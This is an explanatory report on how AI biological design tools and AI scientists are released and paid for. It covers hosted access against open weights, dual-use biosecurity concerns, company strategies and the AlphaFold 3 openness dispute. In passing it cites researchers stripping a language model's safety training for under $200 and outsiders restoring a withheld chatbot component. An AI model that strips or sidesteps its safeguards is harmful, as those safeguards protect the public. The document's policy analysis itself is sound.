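# Closed and paid release of AI tools for biological design and scientific discovery

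## The tools, and the ways they can be released

A biological design tool is an AI model, trained on biological data, that predicts or designs molecules such as proteins or DNA. An AI scientist is a product, usually built on language models, that carries out steps of research such as searching papers, analysing data and proposing hypotheses. Companies now sell both. Most offer hosted access, meaning they keep the model on their own computers and customers use it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive results. The alternative is to publish the model so that others can run it themselves, as academic biology has long tended to do. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the way scientists check and extend each other's work by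 reusing code and data.

Most AI tools for biology are still at least partly open. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports an inventory of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Of 57 leading tools that the compilers examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. But a developer can publish the program and hold back the part that makes it useful, so the figure doesn't show how many of these tools an outsider could run.

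### A design tool and an AI scientist at work

Drug developers often look for a binder, a molecule that attaches firmly to a chosen target in the body. BoltzGen, a model from researchers at MIT and elsewhere, designs binders. The user enters the structure of the target and, if it matters, the patch of surface where the binder should attach. The software generates candidates, predicts how each would fold and fit, and returns a ranked list. In one test, Stark, Faltings and colleagues (2025) chose nine target proteins with no close relative among the known structures of proteins bound to a partner. They generated 60,000 nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) for each target and picked 15 per target, which Adaptyv Bio then tested in the laboratory. Six of the nine targets yielded at least one nanobody that bound at nanomolar strength, the range of stable natural complexes. A parallel campaign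 with ordinary proteins also produced nanomolar binders for six of nine targets.

A computational design is only a sequence. The laboratory still has to obtain DNA that encodes it and use living cells, or an equivalent system, to produce the protein, which may misfold or clump. Tight binding is also not enough to make a medicine. Stark and colleagues point out that it does not show that the molecule will reach its target in the body, stay intact there or avoid binding to other molecules. The customer of a design tool therefore pays for a shortlist of candidates, then pays again to test whether any of them work.

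An AI scientist takes a research question and returns a written report. Users of Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, supply a research objective and a dataset and, after a run of up to 12 hours, receive reports that cite a paper or a piece of analysis code for each statement. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe a run that used chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice to investigate why cooling protects the brain from injury. The report pointed to the recycling of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as had the scientists who collected the data. Other systems under the same label are more limited. According to Mitchener and colleagues, whose system competes with both, Google's AI co-scientist proposes hypotheses without running or analysing experiments, and Sakana's AI Scientist runs computational experiments and writes them up, but only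 in machine learning.

The two products are starting to overlap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools, and developers are adding chat interfaces to design software so that people without training in it can use it. There is little research on how much this helps novices compared with people who already had the skill. Anyone who offers a design tool through an API should therefore expect some of the calls to come from AI agents.

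### Code, data and weights

A trained model has three parts that a developer can release separately. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) explain how useful each part is to the person who receives it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published the paper.

The code contains the model's architecture and algorithms. A specialist can read it to judge whether the method is new and sound, which may be all a journal reviewer needs, but the code alone can't produce designs. Training code produces a model from data, and inference code runs the finished model. Developers sometimes publish only the inference code.

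The training data matter because anyone who has them, the training code and enough computing power can build a model that performs equally well. Carter and Butchello suggest that a developer can still control a tool after publishing its code and data, provided that training is too expensive for most people to repeat. Many biological tools are not that expensive to train. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model in 2023, reportedly cost about $63 million. Moulange and colleagues estimated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular open model that predicts protein structures, cost about $10,000 in 2023 prices, for four weeks on eight graphics processors. If RoseTTAFold's developers had published everything except the trained model, a competitor could have trained an equivalent for about that amount. When training is this cheap, the data are most worth protecting, especially measurements from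 the developer's own laboratory that nobody else has.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the inference code has the finished tool, and can run it without limit and without the developer's knowledge, or copy it for others. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, as a drug company might do with its own unpublished measurements. They can remove safeguards too. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large version of Llama, Meta's language model, with less than $200 of computing.

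Releasing only some parts of a tool does not separate good users from bad ones. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers found that its outputs were too often offensive. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code it needs to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it. Shevlane argues that when a technology has many applications, no partial release of information can allow only the beneficial uses.

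Having the weights is also different from being able to use them. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which is what a developer makes available, from access, which is the hardware, skill and documentation a person needs to use it. Running the largest Llama 3.1 model takes at least eight high-end processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Many biological models are far smaller, but a bench biologist who does not write code may still get more from a web page than from a free download. Carter and Butchello make the same point in favour of APIs, which can bring in more users while the developer keeps the model.

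### From internal use to full release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. Arguments about AI release often reduce these to "open" and "closed". The more open a system is, the more easily outsiders can audit and build on it, and the harder it is for its developer to control. Solaiman separately considers whether access is public or limited to selected people, a choice that can apply to a web page as well as a download.

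The middle of the gradient is attractive because software is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. A developer that hosts a model can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane calls this structured access, and distinguishes controls on use (who may do what with the system) from controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from building a version without the use controls. Companies that make DNA to order are an older example, since they sell a capability and screen what customers ask for. Shevlane also remarked that OpenAI had partly commercial motives, alongside its worry about misuse, for offering its GPT-3 language models only through an interface. Nearly every closed release of a biological tool has the same mix of motives.

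For biological design tools and AI scientists, seven forms cover most of the range.

| Form of release | Who can run it | Who can alter it | Who can inspect it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer | The developer, at any time |
| Partnership | Chosen collaborators, on agreed projects | The developer, and partners if the contract allows | Partners, as far as the contract allows | The developer, within the contract |
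| Web page | Any visitor, or any registered user, within the page's functions | The developer | Users see only what goes in and what comes out | The host, at any time |
| API | Customers' software, in large volumes | The developer; customers only where the API offers fine-tuning | Users can test it systematically but cannot see the weights | The host, at any time |
| Weights on request | Approved applicants, on their own computers | Approved applicants, whatever the licence permits | Approved applicants | The developer can refuse new applicants but cannot reach existing copies |
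| Open weights, restrictive licence | Anyone with the hardware; the licence limits lawful purposes | Anyone, in practice | Anyone, though often without the training data | Nobody |
| Fully open | Anyone, for any purpose | Anyone, including by retraining from scratch | Anyone, including the data | Nobody |

Internal use is common and inherently hard to count. Carter and Butchello note that many companies, including drug developers, treat their models and data as proprietary and guard them closely. Google DeepMind makes AlphaProteo, a model that designs binders, available only through partnerships with select researchers.

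A company can host a tool that it did not develop. Neurosnap and Tamarind Bio, for example, sell access to biological tools through convenient web interfaces. If the tool is an open model, closing the web page removes only that convenience, because anyone can still download the weights. If the host holds the only copy, closing the page ends all use. Toh and Jain write that such a host can, after release, monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off a customer, investigate abuse, update safeguards and retire the model. They argue for tiers of access and do not study whether hosts use these powers.

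Releasing weights on request seems like a middle way. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, does this for non-commercial users and offers hosted access to everybody. Solaiman doubts that such restrictions hold firmly, because researchers share files within their own circles, where the developer cannot see it, though the restrictions still deter some people. The weights of a hosted model can also leak. Stability AI, a British company, offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before a planned release of the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

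A restrictive licence limits only what people may lawfully do with a model. A non-commercial licence can keep a pharmaceutical company from building a product on free weights, because the company has lawyers and a reputation to lose, but it does little to stop someone who already intends to break the law. The licence also separates "open-weight" models from "open source" ones in the strict sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that open-source software normally carries few restrictions, and that developers who publish weights often withhold the training code and data. BoltzGen meets the stricter definition because its developers published the weights, the data and both portions of the code, with the software and weights under the permissive MIT licence.

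Developers can combine forms of release. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and gives away a smaller version for academic research. Others publish a model's outputs in bulk. The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database, for example, lets a biologist look up a predicted structure without running the model. That is enough for many users of a prediction tool, but it is of little help to someone who wants a new molecule.

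The forms of release also differ in whether a developer can reverse them. A company that starts with a web page can publish the weights later, but once it publishes them it cannot take them back. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere.

### Dual use, and who has to decide

The case for keeping control rests on dual use, meaning that a tool can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Carter and Butchello give the example of a model that predicts how an emerging virus will behave. Its predictions can guide vaccine design, but a malicious user could also use them to develop a more harmful virus. Shevlane adds that a system that is harmless when released can become harmful after somebody modifies it, so a developer has to consider modification as well as use.

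The concern is what such tools might enable. In 2023, Moulange and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attempt to cause harm with a biological design tool. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and a laboratory confirmed it, though they think the barriers between designing something and physically making it are shrinking. Most tools are also far less dangerous than the riskiest ones. For example, a model that scores whether two proteins will stick together falls in the lowest of Carter and Butchello's risk tiers, where they see no reason for restrictions.

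So far developers do not seem to have matched the form of release to the danger. The inventory that Chan and colleagues cite found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. It also found that 61.5% of the leading tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the dangerous group at 23% of the leading tools, so the 61.5% is only about 8 tools out of 13. The report also describes accessibility as counting towards the danger rating, so some of the overlap between danger and openness is built in. The same report cites a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards.

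The developer first chooses how to release a tool, often before training starts, because a monitored API has to be included in the budget. Most scientific journals, and many funders, require authors to make data and tools openly available, and several people Carter and Butchello interviewed had negotiated with publishers over what they could withhold. An editor who accepts a paper on a closed tool then has to decide how much readers must be able to check.

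A buyer that runs a copy of a tool on its own computers can keep its targets confidential and use the same version for years. A hosted tool spares the buyer the hardware, but the seller can change or discontinue it. Funders can set conditions on release, and they can also pay for the computing that a small laboratory would need to host its model under supervision, as Carter and Butchello recommend. Developers of biological design tools are hard for officials to supervise. In 2023, as Moulange and colleagues observed, a regulator could easily identify the few companies able to build a model like GPT-4, whereas biological design tools come from academic groups and start-ups all over the world, many of which lack the money or staff for elaborate safeguards.

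## Working out whether a closed or paid release pays

A developer that closes a model has to run a service, and it loses the people who would have downloaded the model and improved it. Whether the revenue makes up for this depends on what the developer can charge for.

Training a model is a large one-time expense, and copying it is almost free. Once a developer publishes the weights, any competitor can host the model and charge little more than the cost of the computing, so the developer can't recover its training costs by selling copies. Keeping the weights private prevents this until someone else builds an equivalent, which may not take long for a model as cheap to train as RoseTTAFold. Larger models give more protection. In *Meta axed his AI biology research team*, Goldman (2024) reports that Alexander Rives, the founder of EvolutionaryScale, said his company's ESM3 had used more computation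 in training than any other language model for biology.

Discoveries are hard to sell because a buyer wants to see one before paying, and once the buyer has seen it there is little left to pay for. A protein design, for example, is just a string of letters. Economists call this problem Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow. Confidentiality agreements solve part of it. Patents solve most of it by giving the owner of a new medicine the exclusive right to sell it for a limited time, so a developer with a good design tool may earn more from a drug than from the tool.

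### Selling access

Suppose a developer keeps its model closed and sells hosted access at $972 a month. If 500 research teams subscribe for a full year without discounts, the income is 500 × $972 × 12 = $5,832,000. At $300,000 a year per employee, that pays for 19 people and leaves almost nothing for computing. The price is also on the high side for a single subscription. Edison Scientific charged $200 a month for its AI scientist Kosmos in December 2025, according to its founders Rodriques and White (2025) in *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science*. At that price, the same 500 teams would bring in $1.2 million a year.

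The developer would still earn some of the $5.8 million if the model were open, because many laboratories will pay someone else to run software for them. If 300 of the 500 teams would still subscribe after the developer published the weights, closing the model adds only the other 200 subscriptions, or about $2.3 million a year. The developer should weigh that amount against whatever it expects to gain from openness. It is difficult to know in advance how many teams would still subscribe, and a developer that has never offered an open version has no data on this.

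### Keeping the model for one's own drugs

Isomorphic Labs is the clearest case of a company that keeps its models for its own use. It came out of Google DeepMind in 2021 to commercialise AlphaFold, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026). Its models now form what it calls a drug design engine, IsoDDE. Isomorphic Labs (2026) says it runs some programmes with partners, naming Novartis, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson, and owns others outright. It has published some results from IsoDDE but keeps the engine proprietary.

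In a typical partnership of this kind, the drug company pays a sum upfront, more when a candidate passes agreed milestones, and a royalty if the drug reaches the market. Isomorphic's first two partnerships, announced in January 2024, included upfront payments of $45 million from Lilly and $37.5 million from Novartis, with up to $2.9 billion more in milestone payments across the two. Lilly's upfront payment equals nearly eight years of income from the 500 teams in the example above.

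The $2.9 billion is much less certain. Nearly nine in ten drugs developed by conventional methods fail in clinical trials, and a successful one can take 10 to 15 years to reach the market, according to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic*. The Business Times' *AI’s billions and slick pledges heap pressure on pharma veterans* reports a forecast by Demis Hassabis, Isomorphic's chief executive, that trials of one of its drugs would be under way before 2027. A company at that stage has to rely on investors' money and partners' early payments for years.

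A model is worth more to a company that uses it to search for molecules if competitors do not have it, since they could use it to search for the same ones. Google DeepMind restricts the weights of AlphaFold 3 to non-commercial users, which is consistent with that interest.

### Satisfying investors and protecting data

Buntz (2026) reported in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’* that Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, bringing its outside capital to about $2.6 billion. The Business Times reported that it had raised another $5 billion by November. The May round alone equals 360 years of income from the 500 subscribing teams.

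A funding round is not income, though, because investors buy part of the company and expect to get back more than they paid. If they value a software business at ten times its yearly revenue, the business with 500 teams would be worth about $58 million, less than half of the $142 million EvolutionaryScale raised in its first funding round. After a round of that size, a company needs many thousands of subscribers or a share in some drugs.

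Investors want the company to own something that others can't copy. Isomorphic told them that it had "proprietary AI and data at the core". But investors pay for more than a closed model. Nat Friedman, who led the investment in EvolutionaryScale with Daniel Gross, told Goldman that he had backed the team because it had invented protein language modelling. The team had earned that reputation through its work at Meta, which had an open research culture.

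Protecting proprietary data can be a stronger reason for closure than protecting the model. Some drugmakers' scientists told CNA that decades of experience and data give them an advantage over AI companies. Lilly gives smaller biotechnology companies access to some of its internal models through a programme called TuneLab. Arrangements like this let a company allow others to use a model without sharing the measurements behind it. A Czech business newsletter, e15's *AI zrychluje vývoj léků a snižuje náklady*, describes a lawsuit against Tempus AI over genetic data that it supplied to drug companies, and a growing risk that AI can re-identify people from DNA data once thought anonymous. A developer with patient data may therefore have legal reasons to withhold it, regardless of its commercial interests.

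### Selling something beside a free model

A company that sells computing, laboratory work or a general AI subscription can profit from free biological models. The cheaper a model is, the more people will use it, and the more they will buy of the products and services needed to use it.

Amazon invested in EvolutionaryScale. Its AWS Bio Discovery service now also offers the free models that Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, released in 2026, according to BioPharm International's *Biohub Open-Source AI Model Targets Protein Design for Drug Discovery* (2026). Amazon can earn money from the service without owning the models. Tamarind Bio, a far smaller company, does the same. It put Biohub's models on its web page, its API and its AI agent on the day of their release, according to its announcement, *ESMFold2 and ESM-C*.

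Nvidia sells the processors on which most of these models run, so more use of biological models, open or closed, means more demand for its processors. It also invested in EvolutionaryScale and provides BioNeMo, a toolkit that lets AI agents use biological models. According to e15, Nvidia has set up a joint AI laboratory with Lilly and built a large computing system with Roche.

Anthropic's paid Claude subscriptions include Claude Science, which connects to open models such as Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026). Customers pay for Claude, the general language model that plans and runs the work, and get the specialised models free.

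Laboratory work is a good thing to sell because nobody can copy it. GenScript Biotech helps companies combine AI tools with fast laboratory testing. Ray Chen, who heads its life science unit, told The Business Times that customers such as Isomorphic work much more intensely than had been typical. A small developer without a laboratory, a cloud business or a popular chatbot has fewer other things to sell, and is more likely to need income from the model itself.

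### Reasons to open a model

Openness can help a company to hire. Researchers want others to read and use their work, and Rives told Goldman that Meta's open culture had made it an "incredible" place to do his. When Edison announced its first funding round, it used the same post to announce a major new release of PaperQA, its open-source literature search tool, and to appeal for engineers and AI researchers. Neither case proves that openness brought in a particular recruit, but candidates have less to judge a laboratory by if it publishes nothing.

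A free version also spreads a tool among people who could not have paid much for it. Academics who learn to use a tool, such as the free version of ESM3, write papers about it, train students on it and sometimes move to companies that can pay for it.

Outsiders can improve an open model, or at least find its faults. BioPharm International expects outside groups to test Biohub's models on a wider range of biological questions, which may expose biases in the training data or poor results on underrepresented targets. The developer of a closed model has to find these faults itself or wait for customers to report them.

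A free model can also undercut a competitor. e15 describes open tools such as OpenFold as an alternative to the closed models of large technology companies, because a drug company can run them on its own computers and depend less on one supplier. A company that earns its money elsewhere may welcome free competition for a rival's paid product. Even if no drug company switches, a decent free alternative limits what a seller can charge.

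### FutureHouse and Edison Scientific

FutureHouse is a non-profit that set out in 2023 to build an AI scientist. It opened its platform to users in May 2025, and that November its leaders created a company, Edison Scientific, to sell the technology. Rodriques and White (2025) explained in *Announcing Edison Scientific* that users had inundated them with requests for higher rate limits (caps on how much each user may run), which FutureHouse could not support. Senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had also asked about the agents.

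They thought that building a product, taking payments and supporting customers was not a proper use of philanthropic funds. Investors would pay for that work and supply more capital more quickly, they argued, so FutureHouse could keep its donations for basic research that nobody else would fund. Part of the staff moved to Edison, and FutureHouse continued to develop AI scientists for basic biology.

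Rodriques and White gave no safety reason for the split, but the reasons they did give are plausible. Heavy users of an AI scientist are expensive to serve, and donors have little reason to pay a drug company's computing bill. But the arrangement creates a conflict of interest. The two founders said they would run both organisations for the time being, with strict controls to prevent self-dealing. A donor to FutureHouse would want to know what those controls are and on what terms Edison may use donor-funded research, but the announcement covers neither.

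Six weeks later Edison raised $70 million from Triatomic Capital, Spark Capital, an unnamed US biotech investor and others. Individual investors included the chief executives of several leading AI companies and leaders of large drug companies, so some of Edison's owners may also be its customers or competitors. The company promised to keep a generous free tier, with 650 credits a month for academics and students, the same allowance as a $200 subscription. Rodriques and White added that they could not promise to keep this up forever. Investors now pay for the free tier, and it will last as long as they are willing to fund it.

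### EvolutionaryScale and Biohub

EvolutionaryScale went the opposite way, from a company to a non-profit. Meta let go of its protein AI team, about a dozen scientists, during cost cuts in August 2023, and Rives started the company with a core group of them to continue the work. In June 2024 it announced ESM3 together with its $142 million funding round. Rives said the size of the round reflected how much computing the models needed.

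The plan resembled Google DeepMind's, with free access for academic research and a paid version for drug companies. It lasted less than a year and a half. On 6 November 2025 Biohub (2025) announced that the EvolutionaryScale team would join it and that Rives would become its head of science. Biohub is a non-profit founded in 2016 and supported by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. Zuckerberg also runs Meta, which paid for the team's work before it became a start-up.

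Accounts of the deal differ. Biohub said only that the team was joining. *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction*, from EvolutionaryScale's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, described a transaction with the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative that moved the team to Biohub. The deals database MergerLinks (2025) records a completed acquisition by the Initiative on undisclosed terms, and Latent Space's introduction to *ESM*, its podcast with Rives, also calls it an acquisition. It seems most likely that the Initiative bought the company and placed its staff in the non-profit. Without a price, outsiders can't tell whether the investors recovered their $142 million.

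On 27 May 2026 Biohub (2026) released three tools free of charge: ESMC, a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences; ESMFold2, which uses what ESMC has learned to predict structures and design binders; and ESM Atlas, a searchable map of 6.8 billion proteins and 1.1 billion predicted structures. The two models are under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. However, the download page, Biohub's *ESMFold2*, also points to notices covering third-party material, which a company should read first.

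Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2 to design binders for five cancer and immunology targets. Depending on the target, 36% to 88% of the small protein designs and 15% to 29% of the designs derived from antibodies bound in the laboratory. These are Biohub's own results. BioPharm International noted the day after the release that outside researchers would still need comparisons with other tools, the negative results and further experiments to judge the models.

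The announcements give no revenue figures, so they don't show whether selling access to ESM3 failed. EvolutionaryScale might have had too few customers, or it might have had plenty and still needed more computing than they could pay for. The announcements do show a change in who pays. Biohub planned to expand its computing tenfold, to 10,000 graphics processors by 2028, and in April 2026 it committed a further $500 million to a programme of biological simulation, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). A philanthropist can pay for training without asking users to pay it back. Priscilla Chan gave open science as the reason for the free release, and Biohub could afford to act on it because it had no investors to repay. A start-up would need a similar patron to do the same.

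### A share in customers' discoveries

A subscription brings a supplier the same income whether its customer finds nothing or a drug worth billions. OpenAI raised the possibility of changing this in January 2026, when its finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created". IP here means intellectual property, such as patents. The Information reported that she gave an example at a panel in Davos: taking a licence to a drug that a customer had discovered with OpenAI's technology.

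Some readers took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of whatever its users discovered. Kevin Weil of OpenAI denied this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. He said that Friar had meant possible agreements with large organisations, which had shown interest, and that OpenAI had no such agreements at the time. Such deals would be negotiated with companies and would not affect individual users. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that on 3 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described one version, in which OpenAI could cover a drug company's AI costs and take a royalty on the resulting drugs. He too said that no such partnership existed.

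Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, compared the proposal to giving Stephen King a free copy of Microsoft Word in return for part of the royalties on his next book. He argued that medicine is held back by clinical trials rather than by finding candidates, and wrote that AI-designed drugs do better in the first phase of trials but are no more likely to win approval. According to CNA, researchers counted 129 AI-enabled drug candidates in clinical testing in March 2026, most of them at an early stage, so it is too soon to know how many will win approval.

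His point about cost is stronger. Suppose a drug programme costs $1 billion and the AI bill is $5 million. A supplier that waives its bill has paid for 0.5% of the programme and could hardly ask for more than a very small royalty. Altman replied that science at the frontier will need so much capital that OpenAI might act as an investor. A supplier that pays for laboratory work and trials can reasonably ask for a larger share, but it then risks losing the money like any other drug investor. Today the drugmaker bears most of that risk. e15 points out that technology companies sell the same tools to many customers and collect payment early in the research, while drug companies pay for the trials.

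Charging a royalty would also require proof that the tool contributed. If a chemist uses four AI systems and changes the molecule by hand, each supplier could claim a share of it. Buyers would do well to look for any clause on ownership of results before using a tool on a valuable project, since removing one afterwards will be much harder.

### Suppliers that develop drugs themselves

A supplier can avoid the argument over royalties by developing its own drugs, but it may then compete with its customers. Anthropic has moved quickly in this direction. In October 2025 it presented itself as a maker of tools for scientists, in contrast to Isomorphic, according to TipRanks. In 2026 it bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up about eight months old whose founders included former Genentech scientists. Coefficient had a platform for planning drug research and finding candidates, but had disclosed no revenue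 and few details of its products, according to Mint's *Anthropic biotech bet and AI's growing importance for Indian pharma*.

News reports put the price of Anthropic's acquisition of Coefficient Bio at about $400 million in stock. Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* reported that neither company had yet responded to a request to confirm the deal. TechInformed noted that sources close to the deal told TechCrunch it had closed, but they would not discuss the amount. If the figure is right, Anthropic paid the equivalent of 69 years of revenue from the 500 subscribing teams, presumably for the people and the platform.

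In June 2026 Anthropic announced drug programmes of its own, focused on rare and neglected diseases. Its executives said this choice avoids competing directly with the drug companies that buy its software, and teaches Anthropic what tools the industry needs. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that the programmes concentrate on the early stages, before trials in people. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) later reported research partnerships with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb and Generate Biomedicines, alongside its own work on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

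So far, Anthropic mostly avoids the diseases that its large customers care about. It could change this policy, though, and rare diseases are profitable for some smaller drug companies. Isomorphic, by contrast, develops its own molecules in fields such as cancer while working with drugmakers such as Novartis and Merck & Co. Charl van Zyl, the chief executive of the Danish drugmaker Lundbeck, told The Business Times that he did not yet regard his AI partners as rivals but that there was "always that risk over time".

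Large drug companies still work with AI companies. Sanofi says most of its staff use Claude every day in an internal app, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams*, and the chief executive of Novartis joined Anthropic's board in 2026. Sarah Nam, who leads AI strategy at AbbVie, said her company would never be at the frontier of technology and that its best course was to choose the right partners. The drug companies also have trial experience and private data that the AI companies lack. Aliza Apple, who runs Lilly's TuneLab, told CNA it would be great for the AI companies "to cure one" disease, in response to talk of curing them all.

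A small biotechnology company has more to worry about because it may have only one or two targets, and its staff's questions to a hosted model can reveal them to the supplier. Claude Science keeps a laboratory's data sets on the laboratory's own systems, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, but a hosted language model still has to receive the text it works on. Before sending anything valuable, the company should ask for a contract that bars the supplier's drug teams from seeing its requests. It can run an open model itself for its most sensitive targets.

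## Choosing what to hand over: weights, code, a web server or nothing

A developer that plans to earn money from a model still has to decide how much of it to release. Google DeepMind revised its decision on AlphaFold 3 within six months, while other groups were rebuilding the model from its published description.

### A paper, a server and no code

AlphaFold 3 takes a list of molecules and predicts the three-dimensional structure they form together. AlphaFold 2 predicted only the structures of proteins, but AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA and ligands, the small molecules that attach to proteins. Ligands are the most important addition for drug companies because many drugs are ligands. Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024) claims an improvement of at least 50% over existing methods in predicting how proteins interact with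 other kinds of molecules.

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 with pseudocode but without the code or the weights. Pseudocode sets out the steps of an algorithm for a programmer to turn into working software. Anyone outside Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and their partners had to use AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial research.

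Users of the server could run only ten predictions a day. They could choose ligands only from a fixed list of common biological molecules, so they could not enter a new drug candidate. Google DeepMind soon raised the daily limit to 20, as The Decoder reported in *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). The limit is now 30, according to *AlphaFold Server*, a training page from EMBL-EBI, the European institute that helps run the AlphaFold database.

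These quotas would hardly affect a biologist studying one pair of proteins, but they rule out large studies. A laboratory that wanted to know which of 100 proteins bind to one another would need predictions for 4,950 pairs, which would take 495 days at ten a day or 165 days at 30.

Google DeepMind's stated reason was commercial. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI science, told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". The server's limits closely matched that reason, since scientists could predict how natural molecules fit together while Isomorphic and its partners kept the ability to test new drugs. The server's terms also forbid users to put its predictions into docking or screening software, which tests how well large numbers of small molecules fit a protein.

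### The protest letter and *Nature*'s defence

On 14 May, ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, sent *Nature*'s editors a letter titled *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a company gaining the prestige of a scientific journal for results that nobody else could reproduce. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported that more than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of the month.

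One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He had asked for the code several times and never received it. According to GEN, he told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, and they did not show him the revised paper before it appeared.

The letter's best point was that outsiders could not check the developers' claims about drug-like molecules, which were central to the paper. The developers had supported those claims with PoseBusters, a benchmark of known structures in which a ligand is attached to a protein. The server allowed only a fixed list of ligands, so outsiders could not use it to rerun that test. The pseudocode did not solve this, because Wankowicz and colleagues expected it would take months to turn into a program of similar accuracy.

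*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind*. She said the journal's policy allows exceptions, editors consider biosecurity and ethics among other factors, and reviewers in such cases receive alternatives such as pseudocode. An editorial on 22 May also argued that companies pay for most of the world's research but publish little of it in journals, so *Nature* wanted to make it possible for their scientists to submit papers.

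The biosecurity argument does not fit what the developers said. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly told journalists that they had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the added biosecurity risk. *Nature* also had a recent precedent to follow if biosecurity had been the concern. Johnson (2024), in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, points to AlphaMissense, a Google DeepMind model that predicts whether small genetic changes cause disease. In 2023 the company published the code but held back parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses. Other researchers could study the method and rebuild the model with enough effort, but could not download the finished tool.

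The argument about private research is better. If *Nature* had insisted on public code, Google DeepMind might have announced AlphaFold 3 on its own website with no reviewers and no pseudocode. One reader commented under the Retraction Watch article that the company could have kept everything secret or charged for each prediction. But without requiring public code, the editors could have asked Google DeepMind to give the reviewers, who couldn't run the model, confidential access to test it on ligands they chose. This would have done Isomorphic very little harm.

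An editor who has made an exception for a company will also find it hard to refuse one to a university group that has founded a start-up. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who leads the OpenFold project at Columbia University, complained to GEN of a double standard under which academics must supply their code but an industrial laboratory need not. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford University told *Nature* that what it had published was "in fact an advertisement and at best a white paper".

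### The code, and weights for academics

Google DeepMind quickly gave way. By 16 May, after more than 500 people had signed the letter, Kohli and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic had announced on X that they would release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. Johnson warned that a post on X did not bind the company. Google DeepMind kept the promise narrowly, publishing the code on 11 November 2024 and inviting academics to apply for the weights. *Nature* had said it would update the paper when the code came out, and it published *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) on 27 November.

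The protest probably influenced the decision, since the company made its promise within days of the letter. By November the company also had less to protect, because other groups had already released their own versions.

The application form for the weights of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* asks for an applicant's name, country, institution and the institution's website. Universities, non-profit organisations, research institutes, government bodies, educational bodies and journalists may apply. Google decides at its own discretion and aims to reply within two to three business days. Each file of weights contains an identifier linked to the application, which should let Google trace a leaked copy to the applicant who received it. The file is about 1 GB, according to Boston University, so anyone who has it could easily share it.

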